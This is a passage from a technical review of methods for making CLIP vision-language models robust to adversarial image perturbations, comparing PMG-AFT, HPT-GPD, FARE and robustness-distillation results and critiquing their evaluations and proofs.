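FARE keeps the student's whole embedding close to the original model's. A looser target is the original's predictions, meaning the probabilities it gives to a fixed list of class names. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, combine this target with ordinary labels in a method called PMG-AFT. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who worked on diffusion models.)

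### What CLIP forgets

Fine-tuning CLIP on one dataset damages its zero-shot classification of others. Wang and colleagues measured the damage by fine-tuning the image encoder of a CLIP ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and testing it on TinyImageNet and 15 other datasets. The table gives averages over all 16, with perturbations of up to 1/255 in both training and attacks.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
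|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.98% | 17.38% | 1.74% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.76% | 13.79% | Not reported |
| TeCoA | 46.99% | 26.96% | 10.33% |
| PMG-AFT | 55.71% | 31.95% | 17.91% |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by 5 points, and adversarial fine-tuning with TeCoA lowered it by 13. With TeCoA, it fell from 89.52% to 66.79% on CIFAR-10 and from 50.84% to 18.88% on EuroSAT. TeCoA also moved the encoder's weights further from their original values than ordinary fine-tuning did.

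TeCoA also lost 7 points of clean accuracy on TinyImageNet, the dataset it was fine-tuned on, so part of this loss comes from the usual reduction in clean accuracy under adversarial training rather than from forgetting.

The PGD column greatly overstates robustness. On PCAM, the original CLIP kept 51.61% accuracy under PGD-10 but only 0.16% under AutoAttack. PMG-AFT's lead over TeCoA does hold up under AutoAttack, growing from 5.0 points under PGD to 7.6, and it appears on 15 of the 16 datasets. But all the ablations below use PGD-10, so they may overstate robustness too.

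### The three terms of the loss

Let q be the output of the frozen original and p the student's. PGD finds the attacked image x' by raising the student's cross-entropy with the true label. The loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x'),y\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,q(x')\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p(x)\big).$$

The first term alone is TeCoA. The second term is the guide, and the third is a consistency term like the one in TRADES, but with the two outputs in the opposite order. The second and third terms each have a weight of 1 in the main experiments. The guide makes a training epoch about half again as long, increasing it from 551 seconds to 849.

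Here the frozen original CLIP receives the attacked image, so the inequality in the first section doesn't apply, because it relies on the teacher's output for the clean image. The student starts as a copy of the original, so early attacks on the student fool both networks. The label term in the loss then pulls the student towards the right class, while matching the original's predictions keeps it at the wrong one.

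A two-class example shows how strong this conflict could be. Suppose the original CLIP gives the correct class a probability of only 0.1 on an attacked image. Without the consistency term, the loss is lowest when the student gives that class a probability of about 0.68 at α = 0.5, 0.48 at α = 1 and 0.33 at α = 2. Wang and colleagues chose α = 1, so a student that minimized this loss would still narrowly misclassify the image.

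The conflict may ease as training goes on, because attacks made on a more robust student may fool the original CLIP less often. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the original CLIP misclassified the attacked training images, but their results on TinyImageNet fit the example. With β = 1, accuracy under PGD fell from 18.75% to 14.84% and then 6.25% as α rose from 0.5 to 1 and then 2. They interpret the lower robustness as a sign of less overfitting, which is also possible. Giving the original CLIP the clean image instead would help distinguish the two explanations, but they didn't try it.

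The supplement to *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* justifies the guide theoretically by arguing that minimising the first two terms maximises the mutual information between the student and the original. The derivation doesn't work because it introduces H(·,·) as cross-entropy but expands it with an identity for joint entropy. It also treats the entropy of the original's output as constant because the original is frozen, but that output changes with the attacked image.

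### What the guide adds

The supplement also varies the two weights. These are again averages over 16 datasets.

| Guide (α) | Consistency (β) | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 46.99% | 26.96% |
| 1 | 0 | 58.28% | 28.44% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 56.72% | 30.86% |
| 1 | 1 | 55.71% | 31.95% |
| 1 | 2 | 54.19% | 31.52% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 53.37% | 31.28% |
| 2 | 1 | 57.20% | 29.45% |

Adding only the guide to TeCoA raises clean accuracy by 11.3 points, nearly to the original CLIP's level, but raises robust accuracy by only 1.5 points. The robust gain comes from CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT, where robust accuracy rose by 14.6 and 13.0 points. It fell by an average of 0.3 points over the other 14 datasets.

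The consistency term has the opposite effect. With α fixed at 1, raising β from 0 to 1 raises robust accuracy by 3.5 points and lowers clean accuracy by 2.6 points. The robust accuracy of 31.52% reported at β = 2 is probably a misprint, because the 16 scores listed for that run average 32.52%. If so, robustness was still rising with β, and the chosen setting wasn't the most robust one tested.

In PMG-AFT, the guide mainly preserves clean accuracy. Most of the extra robustness seems to come from the consistency term, which trains the student's outputs on adversarial images to match its own outputs on clean ones. The paper doesn't report a run with the consistency term and no guide, the one run that could settle this. Halving the guide's weight at β = 1 lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points and robust accuracy by only 0.7, which suggests that removing the guide would hurt robustness little.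 However, the guide could matter indirectly by keeping the student's clean outputs accurate enough to be useful targets.

Results with CIFAR-100 as the training set support the same conclusion. TeCoA lost only 4 points of average clean accuracy there, so the guide had little lost accuracy to recover, and PMG-AFT's clean accuracy was only 0.7 points higher than TeCoA's. PMG-AFT's robust accuracy was still 4.7 points higher (26.06% compared with 21.35%), as one would expect if the robustness came mostly from the consistency term.

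Adding terms to the loss also reduces the relative weight of the hard labels, which might limit overfitting regardless of what the terms contain. Wang and colleagues tested one other way of staying near the original CLIP, averaging its weights with the fine-tuned ones. PMG-AFT had higher clean and robust accuracy, so its benefit doesn't come only from moving the weights less. They didn't test a guide with uninformative outputs, such as smoothed labels, which would show how much the original's knowledge matters.

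They did compare different things for the guide to match:

| What the student matches | Distance | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | KL divergence | 55.71% | 31.95% |
| Predictions | L2 distance | 48.21% | 27.23% |
| Features | L2 distance | 38.32% | 22.90% |
| Features | Cosine | 52.98% | 24.53% |

Matching features by L2 distance was worse than having no guide at all. FARE succeeded with feature matching, but it takes its target from the clean image and has no competing label term. The distances compared here also have very different scales, and Wang and colleagues don't mention tuning the weight for each one. The comparison therefore supports using the KL divergence in this particular loss more than it counts against feature targets in general.

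### Later tests with better baselines

Part of PMG-AFT's lead over TeCoA could come from comparing against a weak version of TeCoA. Schlarmann and colleagues retrained TeCoA on the same CLIP architecture at 1/255, and their model clearly beat the original TeCoA network on ImageNet and other datasets. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* adopts their settings instead of TeCoA's original two attack steps and ten epochs.

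PMG-AFT kept its lead in a newer comparison by Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026; not the Cui of LBGAT), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, used a perturbation budget of 2/255 for training and testing, and averaged the results over 16 datasets.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
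| Original CLIP | 65.60% | 0.35% |
| TeCoA | 49.20% | 26.33% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.08% | 31.99% |
| FARE | 57.09% | 29.34% |
| AGFT | 56.35% | 33.60% |
| TRAG | 59.60% | 35.09% |

The AGFT row is the most useful for judging a non-robust teacher because AGFT, as Cui and colleagues describe it, replaces the hard labels with the original model's softened predictions. It beats TeCoA by about 7 points on both measures. On ImageNet, where TeCoA trains on the true labels, AGFT's robust accuracy is 32.77% and TeCoA's is 23.25%. If the targets are the main difference between the two methods, the original model's predictions can add robustness as well as preserve clean accuracy, at least when they replace the labels. In CKTAT's CIFAR-10 results, softened labels from a standard teacher also beat hard ones.

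### Which changes the predictions can detect

Cui and colleagues also work out why matching predictions preserves only part of what CLIP knows. Let Δ be the difference between the student's embedding and the original's, both scaled to length 1, and let $s_i$ be the text embedding of class i. For small differences,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\approx\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\sum_{i<j}q_i\,q_j\big[(s_i-s_j)\cdot\Delta\big]^2,$$

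where τ is CLIP's own temperature. The loss penalises a change in the embedding only if it alters how the image compares with two of the listed classes, and only in proportion to the product of their probabilities.

For the cat photograph in the first section, the cat–dog comparison has 20 times the weight of the cat–truck comparison at T = 1. Softening the outputs to T = 3 reduces this ratio to 2.7, so a higher temperature spreads the guide's weight more evenly across the comparisons.

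Whatever the temperature, this term doesn't penalize changes that affect none of the listed classes. The embeddings of CLIP ViT-B/32 have 512 dimensions, and the differences between TinyImageNet's 200 class embeddings span at most 199 of them. The student can drift freely in the other 313 or more, even if a later task with other class names depends on them. FARE has the opposite weakness because it weights every direction equally. In the table above, FARE is somewhat less robust than PMG-AFT but preserves more clean accuracy, though other differences between the two methods may also contribute.

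With TRAG, Cui and colleagues try to get the benefits of both. They slightly vary the input to CLIP's text encoder around known class descriptions and measure which way the text embedding moves. Training then penalizes the student most for drifting in those directions, which can include distinctions that the class list doesn't make. TRAG's results are the best in the table, but they come from the team that designed it.

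The guide also doesn't fully prevent overfitting. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) compares PMG-AFT, trained on ImageNet, with AdvFLYP, trained on images and captions from the web. Under PGD-10 at 1/255, PMG-AFT scored higher than AdvFLYP on ImageNet (39.42% vs. 31.15%) but slightly lower on average across four ImageNet variants (19.66% vs. 20.64%).

### Training only the prompts

Another way to limit forgetting is to freeze CLIP's weights and train only prompts, which are small sets of learned values added to the network's input. Wang and colleagues tried this version of PMG-AFT on TinyImageNet. It reached 36.03% clean accuracy and 22.74% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 28.50% and 18.27% for TeCoA's prompts. Both of PMG-AFT's figures are far below those for full fine-tuning, and its clean accuracy is 24 points below the original CLIP's. Freezing the weights evidently doesn't prevent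 forgetting by itself, because a prompt that helps on one dataset also changes the input for every other dataset.

In *Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024) train a student's prompts for both the image and the text encoder on adversarial examples. The teacher is a clean CLIP model of the same size. They tested the method on 11 datasets with 100-step PGD at a budget of 1/255 and with AutoAttack. They report better clean and robust accuracy than earlier adversarial prompt tuning, and conclude that a non-robust teacher can improve both.

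The lead over earlier methods can't be credited to the teacher alone. Most of those methods learned prompts for only one of the two encoders, so the student here also has more trainable parameters. The extra distillation term also changes the balance between the loss terms, as it does in PMG-AFT.

The teacher also differs from PMG-AFT's frozen guide because it is tuned, so its predictions can reflect what it learned from the task as well as from CLIP's pretraining. A gain from this teacher therefore doesn't show that CLIP's original predictions would have been enough. Luo and colleagues didn't test a teacher of another size, so their experiments can't show whether a larger CLIP would have guided the same student better.

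## One CLIP model labelling the attacks made on another

PMG-AFT's frozen guide starts as an exact copy of the student, so early attacks on the student fool the guide too. Fu, Huang and Zhang try to avoid this in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* by choosing a guide with a different architecture. Their student is a CLIP ViT-B/32, as in the PMG-AFT experiments, and their guide is an unmodified CLIP ViT-B/16, which divides images into smaller patches. Attacks on the student often fail to fool this guide, so it can label the attacked images. The method is HPT-GPD (Heterogeneous Proxy Transfer via Generalization-Pivot Decoupling).

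### Attacks that fail on another CLIP

Fu and colleagues first tested four CLIP models, two vision transformers and two ResNets, on attacks made against each of the other three, using PGD-10 at a budget of 1/255. The ViT-B/32 lost no more than 20% of its performance on several datasets, while the ResNets lost more. When the budget for attacks on the ViT-B/32 was raised to 4/255 and 8/255, the other CLIP models still kept at least three quarters of their clean accuracy. ALIGN, a vision-language model outside the CLIP family, lost between 0.2 and 4 points on seven datasets.

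Fu and colleagues call this *proxy adversarial robustness*. It differs from robustness in the usual sense because a transferred attack tests only one image within the budget, selected using another model's gradient. The resistance disappears when the attack targets the teacher's own architecture directly. In tests by Cui and colleagues, an unmodified CLIP ViT-B/16 ranked a correct caption first for 82.60% of clean photographs from Flickr30k, a set of captioned images, but for only 0.30% of attacked ones.

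Fu and colleagues suspect that the effect comes from training a vision-language model's image and text encoders together. They found no such resistance among seven ordinary classifiers, which scored between 6% and 15% on attacks made against a different network. But all seven were convolutional networks, and ordinary classifiers can also resist attacks made on one another when their designs differ more. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) reports that attacks on a large convolutional classifier fooled a ViT-L/16 on 5.7% of images from CIFAR-10, 15.5% from CIFAR-100 and 11.8% from ImageNet.

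Patch size may be part of the explanation. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) found that attacks transfer extremely well between vision transformers with the same patch size, and Fu and colleagues' teacher and student have different patch sizes. They write that they couldn't isolate its effect because CLIP has no suitable variants. But *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) lists dozens of public CLIP-type models, including several ViT-B/16s and several ViT-B/32s trained on different data. Testing one ViT-B/16 on attacks made against another would help separate the effects of architecture and training data.

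The success rate of a transferred attack also depends on which attack is used. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, the success rates of six attacks ranged from 39.78% to 87.76% with a ViT-B/16 as the source and a ViT-S/16 as the target. Fu and colleagues used PGD-10, which isn't designed to transfer, so their results are weak evidence of how well the teacher would resist an attack that is.

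### Two losses and two learning rates

Let q be the output of the ViT-B/16 teacher and p the output of the ViT-B/32 student. A two-step PGD attack on the student produces x'. Training has two stages, each with its own loss:

$$L_{\text{warm-up}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,q(x)\big),\qquad L_{\text{transfer}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,q(x')\big).$$

The teacher labels the clean image in the warm-up and the attacked image in the transfer stage, where its resistance to attacks on the student matters. Neither stage's loss contains the true label, though PGD presumably uses it to find the attacked image, x'.

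The warm-up has a learning rate of 0.00005, which changes the student slowly. After each epoch, Fu and colleagues update a running average of its weights, starting from the original ViT-B/32:

$$\bar\theta_k=0.9\,\bar\theta_{k-1}+0.1\,\theta_k.$$

The original weights still make up 59% of this average after five epochs. The averaged model should be slightly robust and almost as accurate as the original on clean images.

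The transfer stage begins again from the original weights, with a learning rate of 0.05, a thousand times higher. Before each later epoch, Fu and colleagues move the student halfway back to the average from the warm-up:

$$\theta^{\text{start}}_e=0.5\,\theta^{\text{end}}_{e-1}+0.5\,\bar\theta.$$

This limits how far the student can drift. Suppose every epoch moves the weights by the same amount u in the same direction. A student that starts at the average would be u away from it after one epoch, 1.5u after two and 1.75u after three. It would never reach 2u, whereas without the pull it would be 10u away after ten epochs.

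Fu and colleagues found that their method needed a high learning rate in the transfer stage for robustness and a low one in the warm-up for clean accuracy. An epoch took 1,486 seconds on their graphics card, compared with 1,112 for TeCoA and 1,817 for PMG-AFT.

### The main results

Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the student on TinyImageNet and tested it on TinyImageNet and 15 other datasets. These are the averages at a budget of 1/255:

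| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP ViT-B/32 | 59.88% | 17.38% | 1.74% |
| PMG-AFT | 55.18% | 29.95% | 5.58% |
| HPT-GPD | 57.75% | 35.16% | 11.43% |

HPT-GPD has the highest robust accuracy under both attacks, and its clean accuracy is only about two points lower than the original CLIP's. It is also more accurate than TeCoA under PGD-10 at larger perturbation bounds, with 17.76% against 7.89% at 4/255 and 5.73% against 1.35% at 8/255.

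The student's average robust accuracy under AutoAttack is less than a third of its average under PGD-10. Most of the remaining accuracy comes from three datasets of small, simple photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10), and the student averages only 5.5% on the other 13. Its accuracy falls from 25.69% under PGD-10 to 0.12% under AutoAttack on the satellite images of EuroSAT, and from 58.15% to 0.87% on PCAM. Fu and colleagues ran only AutoAttack's two PGD variants, so the full attack could lower these figures further.

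HPT-GPD's lead over PMG-AFT is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues, who designed PMG-AFT, reported 17.91% for it under AutoAttack with the same architecture, fine-tuning dataset, test datasets and budget. That is 6.5 points above HPT-GPD and more than three times what Fu and colleagues measured for PMG-AFT. Neither paper explains the difference. Fu and colleagues also leave TeCoA out of their AutoAttack table. Wang and colleagues reported 10.33% for it, only 1.1 points below HPT-GPD.

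Fu and colleagues say that they trained and tested all baselines under the same settings. But their PGD-10 scores for TeCoA match those of Wang and colleagues to the second decimal place on all 16 datasets, so Fu and colleagues probably copied those scores. Only the PMG-AFT and HPT-GPD results appear to come from new runs.

### The gap between PGD and AutoAttack

A fall of 24 points isn't typical of CLIP models after adversarial fine-tuning. *AGFT* (2026) tested PMG-AFT at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, and each time PMG-AFT's accuracy was 1.5 to 1.6 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* found a two-point gap for PMG-AFT at 1/255.

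The exception in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* is TGA-ZSR, which trains the student to attend to the same parts of an image as the original CLIP. It scored higher than PMG-AFT under PGD-10 but close to zero under AutoAttack. The paper that introduced TGA-ZSR, *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024), had reported that it beat the other methods under AutoAttack too.

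| Tests by | Network | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | PMG-AFT | 31.95% | 17.91% |
| Fu and colleagues | PMG-AFT | 29.95% | 5.58% |
| Fu and colleagues | HPT-GPD | 35.16% | 11.43% |
| *Finetune Like You Pretrain* | Original CLIP | 3.06% | 0.05% |
| *Finetune Like You Pretrain* | PMG-AFT | 35.85% | 33.89% |
| *Finetune Like You Pretrain* | TGA-ZSR | 37.93% | 0.07% |
| *AGFT* | PMG-AFT | 41.66% | 40.09% |

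The overall levels aren't comparable, because *AGFT* and *Finetune Like You Pretrain* fine-tuned PMG-AFT on ImageNet instead of TinyImageNet and used different sets of test data. The gaps between the two attacks are more informative.

Part of HPT-GPD's gap probably comes from a weak PGD test. Wang and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both report that the original CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 42.18% on CIFAR-10 under PGD-10 at 1/255. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* reports 0.77% for the same model and dataset under an attack with the same name, budget and number of steps. The published settings don't explain the difference, but Fu and colleagues built their method on Wang and colleagues' PMG-AFT implementation, so both groups may have used the same weak attack.

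The other possible cause is gradient masking in the student. TGA-ZSR's result shows that this can happen even when the PGD test is stronger. Running the PGD test from *Finetune Like You Pretrain* on HPT-GPD would help distinguish the two causes, but that paper doesn't include HPT-GPD, and neither do *AGFT* and *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026). The last paper reports 38.09% for PMG-AFT and 37.62% for TeCoA under AutoAttack, averaged over 15 datasets, which suggests that PMG-AFT is not always much better than TeCoA.

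### An adaptive attack that is weaker than PGD

A defence needs testing against an attacker who knows how it works, so Fu and colleagues ran what they call an adaptive attack, a version of PGD that combines the gradients of the student and the teacher. The student's accuracy under this attack was 42.48%, and they conclude that it is robust to adaptive attacks.

But the student scored only 35.16% under plain PGD-10, so the adaptive attack is the weaker one. Robust accuracy is at most the lowest score under any attack within the budget, which here is 11.43%. An attacker who knows about the teacher can always ignore it and attack the student alone, so an adaptive attack that is weaker than attacking the student alone is badly designed.

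Including the teacher's gradient mostly weakens the attack on the student. The deployed system contains only the student, so the attacker gains nothing by also fooling the teacher. Suppose the two gradients are unrelated, have the same typical size and follow a normal distribution across pixels. A step along the sign of their sum then raises the student's loss only 1/√2, or about 71%, as much as a step along the sign of the student's gradient alone. This is roughly equivalent to cutting the perturbation budget from 1/255 to 0.71/255.

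Fu and colleagues attribute the high score to the student and teacher each resisting attacks made on the other. That would explain why the combined attack is weak, but it is not evidence that the student is robust.

### What the ablations separate

Fu and colleagues tested the two losses as follows, again using PGD-10:

| Losses | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 55.18% | 29.95% |
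| Transfer only | 52.31% | 38.06% |
| Warm-up and transfer | 57.75% | 35.16% |

The first row is mislabelled, or at least misleading, because its numbers are those of PMG-AFT, which has its own CLIP guide. The comparison therefore doesn't show what happens without a teacher.

Adding the warm-up raises clean accuracy by 5.4 points and lowers robust accuracy by 2.9 points. These changes can't be attributed to the warm-up loss alone, because the warm-up also supplies the averaged weights that pull the student back during the transfer stage. Averaging with the original CLIP's weights might preserve much of the clean accuracy whichever loss the warm-up used.

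The most useful missing experiment would use the warm-up loss throughout, with the higher learning rate and the same averaging. The teacher would then label only clean images, so its resistance to transferred attacks wouldn't matter. If the student did just as well, proxy robustness would explain little of HPT-GPD's success. Running TeCoA with the same learning rates and averaging would show how much, if anything, the teacher adds.

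Two other controls show that the teacher alone isn't enough. When the student learned from the ViT-B/16 on clean images only, it scored 11.72% under PGD-10, below the original CLIP's 17.38%. An ensemble of the two unmodified CLIP models scored 18.07%. If the attack used both models' gradients, as a test of an ensemble should, it found changes that fooled them together even though each resists attacks made on the other.

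Fu and colleagues also compared the unmodified teacher with one they had first adversarially fine-tuned on TinyImageNet. This experiment used only the transfer loss. With the fine-tuned teacher, the student's accuracy on TinyImageNet under PGD-10 rose from 31.30% to 51.88%, but its average on nine other datasets fell from 43.2% to 25.6%.

They conclude that adversarial fine-tuning makes the teacher unsuitable, but the problem seems to be that this particular teacher had lost much of CLIP's general knowledge. Its student averaged 30.6% on clean images from the nine other datasets, and PGD-10 lowered this by five points, so the student's main weakness was recognising the images rather than resisting attacks. A fairer comparison would use a robust teacher that keeps more of CLIP's general knowledge, such as a ViT-B/16 trained with FARE.

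### The error in the proof

*Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* has passed peer review at the journal *Frontiers of Computer Science*, but the proof of its main bound contains an error. The bound concerns the student's loss against the true label y, added up over the attacked and the clean image. Averaged over the data, it has the form

$$L(p(x'),y)+L(p(x),y)\;\le\;L(p(x'),q(x))+L(p(x),q(x))+2L(q(x),y).$$

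The proof assumes the triangle inequality, L(A, C) ≤ L(A, B) + L(B, C). Fu and colleagues say this holds for convex losses such as cross-entropy and KL divergence, but convexity doesn't guarantee it. Squared distance is convex, yet the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, while the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

KL divergence fails in a similar way. Take three distributions over two outcomes, in which the first outcome has probability 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. Then

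$$\mathrm{KL}(0.5\,\|\,0.1)=0.511,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(0.5\,\|\,0.25)+\mathrm{KL}(0.25\,\|\,0.1)=0.144+0.092=0.236.$$

The direct divergence is more than twice the sum of the two steps.

Total variation does obey the triangle inequality. In this example, the direct distance is 0.40, and the two steps of 0.25 and 0.15 add up to 0.40. If L is total variation, the bound is correct, and its part for the attacked image is the one derived in the first section. Pinsker's inequality connects total variation to the training loss, whichever order the two outputs are in within the KL divergence.

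The repaired bound still doesn't guarantee that HPT-GPD works. As with the inequality in the first section, PGD may miss the attacks that matter most, and here it runs for only two steps. Fu and colleagues also argue that averaging the weights keeps the student's clean output close to the teacher's, but averaging keeps the student close to the original ViT-B/32. The teacher is a ViT-B/16, whose predictions can differ from the ViT-B/32's even before training.

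The paper gives a second bound for the transfer stage, which is also correct with total variation. This bound compares the attacked student with q(x') instead of q(x), so one of the two clean-error terms becomes the teacher's error on x'. This error is small as long as attacks on the student don't fool the teacher, but training may change whether they do.

### When the student becomes more like its teacher

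A student that reduced the transfer loss to zero on every image within the budget would not be robust, because it would match the teacher's output even on the images that fool the teacher. The warm-up loss has a better optimum, at which the student keeps the teacher's clean output across the whole budget.

A small example shows how the transfer loss can train a student badly. Suppose an image whose true class is positive has two features, both equal to 0.5. The student predicts "positive" when the first feature is above zero, and the teacher does the same with the second. An attack can change each feature by up to 1.

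1. The attack on the student lowers the first feature to −0.5. The student is now wrong, but the teacher still predicts "positive" and supplies a correct label.
2. Training on such labels teaches the student to rely on the second feature instead.
3. The next attack lowers the second feature to −0.5. Both networks now predict "negative", so they agree and the loss is low, but both are wrong.

The teacher resisted the first attack only because the student relied on a different feature. Real networks use many features, and the student may not come to resemble the teacher this closely in ten epochs of training, especially as its weights are regularly pulled back towards their original values. The transfer loss can therefore help in practice, even though the network that minimises it is vulnerable.

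A student that becomes slightly robust may also produce attacks that transfer better. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) found that targeted attacks made on slightly robust networks work better against other models, including CLIP, than those made on non-robust networks. It allowed perturbations of up to 16/255, far larger than the 1/255 used here, so the effect on HPT-GPD may be smaller. The result also makes it less certain that PMG-AFT's guide recovers as its student becomes more robust.

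Fu and colleagues measured the teacher's resistance using attacks on the original ViT-B/32. They don't report the teacher's accuracy on attacks made against the student during or after training, which are the images the teacher has to label.

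## When a larger or more accurate teacher helps and when it hurts

Fu and colleagues taught their ViT-B/32 with a CLIP model of about the same size, and most other experiments with non-robust teachers also use only one size of teacher. The table compares the main experiments. A percentage after a teacher's name is its clean accuracy, on CIFAR-10 for the ordinary classifiers and on ImageNet for CLIP. The last column gives the change in the student's robust accuracy relative to the baseline in brackets.

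| Method | Teacher | Teacher's size relative to student | Student | Target | Attack | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | ResNet-18 (94.75%) | 5 times larger | MobileNetV2 | Soft labels, T = 30 for both networks | PGD-20, 8/255 | −2.3 (hard labels) |
| RSLAD | WideResNet-34-10 | 4 times larger | ResNet-18 | Soft labels, T = 1 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | −3.0 (hard labels, usual settings) |
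| LBGAT | ResNet-18, trained jointly | 4 times smaller | WideResNet-34-10 | Logits | AutoAttack, 0.031 | +0.2 (TRADES) |
| LTD | WideResNet-34-10 (at least 94.5%) | Same | WideResNet-34-10 | Soft labels, τ = 5 for the teacher only | AutoAttack, 8/255 | +2.0 (TRADES) |
| CKTAT | ResNet-18 | Same | Copy of teacher | Soft labels, τ = 5 for the teacher only | AutoAttack, 8/255 | +3.2 (TRADES) |
| TgRA | WideResNet-34 | Same | Copy of teacher | Soft labels, T = 1 | PGD-20, 8/255 | +0.7 (TRADES) |
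| Robust self-training | WideResNet-28-10 (96.0%) | Same | WideResNet-28-10 | Hard labels on extra images | PGD-40, 8/255 | +8.4 (TRADES, no extra images) |
| DAD | CLIP ViT-L/14 (79.9%) | 14 times larger | ResNet-34 | Soft labels on images that raise the teacher's loss | AutoAttack | Student scores 0.0% |
| FARE | CLIP ViT-L/14 (74.9%) | Same | Copy of teacher | Embeddings | Two PGD variants, 4/255 | +0.5 (TeCoA) |
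| PMG-AFT | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Same | Copy of teacher | Predictions on attacked images, plus true labels | AutoAttack, 1/255 | +7.6 (TeCoA) |
| HPT-GPD | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Similar | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Predictions on clean and attacked images | Two PGD variants, 1/255 | +1.1 (TeCoA, from another paper) |

Every gain in robustness comes from a teacher at most slightly larger than its student, and both losses come from teachers four to five times larger. Teacher size may not be the cause of the losses, because the two losing methods also used temperatures that later work avoided. ResNet-18 students also lost robustness in Zhou and Pei's capacity experiment, where the teachers were probably ResNet-18s too, and so no larger than the students.

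The table gives even less evidence about the effect of accuracy, since the CIFAR-10 teachers with a listed accuracy all score about 95%. Uesato et al. and Carmon et al. varied the accuracy of a standard teacher and found that large changes had little effect on the student's robustness, but the teacher supplied only hard labels.

Three studies vary the teacher directly, but all three use adversarially trained teachers, so their results may not apply to non-robust ones.

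### Robust saturation

*Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* used RSLAD to train a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 with six teachers, which were ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-34-10, WideResNet-34-20 and WideResNet-70-16. The student's accuracy under AutoAttack rose with teacher size up to WideResNet-34-10 and then fell, although the teachers kept getting more robust. Zi and colleagues call this robust saturation and attribute it to teachers that are too complex for the student to learn from.

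With teachers smaller than WideResNet-34-10, the student could become more robust than its teacher, most clearly when both were ResNet-18s. Training the same architecture again on the first model's soft labels was enough to improve robustness, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on the teacher being better at the task.

The decline is harder to interpret because it begins where the teachers' training recipe changes. Zi and colleagues trained the four smaller teachers with TRADES but took the two largest from another project, which used its own recipe.

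### Fifteen teachers for one student

In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) tested the size explanation with 15 teachers from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. They distilled each teacher into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with six methods and averaged the student's accuracy under AutoAttack.

The students' averages ranged from 41.81% to 51.87%, while TRADES without a teacher reached 46.46%. The most robust teacher, a 366-million-parameter network from Bartoldson and colleagues, scored 73.71%, but its students averaged only 43.17%. The best students came from the second least robust teacher, which scored 56.94%.

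Correlations calculated from Lee and Chung's tables show that a teacher's size and accuracy predict little about its student's average. Across the 15 teachers, that average has a correlation of 0.06 with the teacher's size, −0.18 with its clean accuracy and −0.33 with its robust accuracy. Four teachers share the WideResNet-28-10 architecture, but their students' averages differ by up to 6.7 points. Lee and Chung conclude that the capacity gap can't be the whole explanation.

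Size could still matter, because the 15 teachers also differ in how they were trained. In three pairs, both teachers come from the same paper and differ mainly in size, and in each pair the larger teacher has the less robust students, by 1.5, 3.3 and 4.7 points. A later paper by the same two researchers adds a third size to one of these pairs. The three teachers below come from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, and the four columns on the right give the student's accuracy under AutoAttack. AdaAD uses the teacher to generate attacks as well as labels, and IGDM also trains the student to match how the teacher's output changes when the input is perturbed.

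| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher's own AutoAttack accuracy | ARD | RSLAD | AdaAD | IGDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 variant | 13 million | 58.50% | 44.12% | 46.61% | 49.51% | 50.46% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 63.38% | 40.94% | 41.08% | 43.01% | 44.26% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 66.10% | 40.07% | 38.40% | 40.51% | 43.91% |

The student gets worse with each larger teacher, whichever training method is used. The last row comes from the later paper, whose student was presumably also a ResNet-18. For a teacher that appears in both papers, the results agree to within about a point, so the smallest differences in the table mean little.

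This is the clearest evidence that a larger teacher can hurt the student when the recipe stays the same. Size may still affect the student indirectly, for example through the confidence of the teacher's labels.

### Attacks on the student that also move the teacher

Lee and Chung found a much better predictor in how the teacher responds to attacks made on the student. Let q be the teacher's output, x_S the image attacked to fool the student and x_T the same image attacked to fool the teacher. They call the student's attack transferable if

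$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x_S)\,\|\,q(x)\big)\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x_S)\,\|\,q(x_T)\big).$$

An attack on the student must move the teacher's output closer to what an attack on the teacher would produce than to the teacher's clean output. The teacher's predicted class doesn't have to change.

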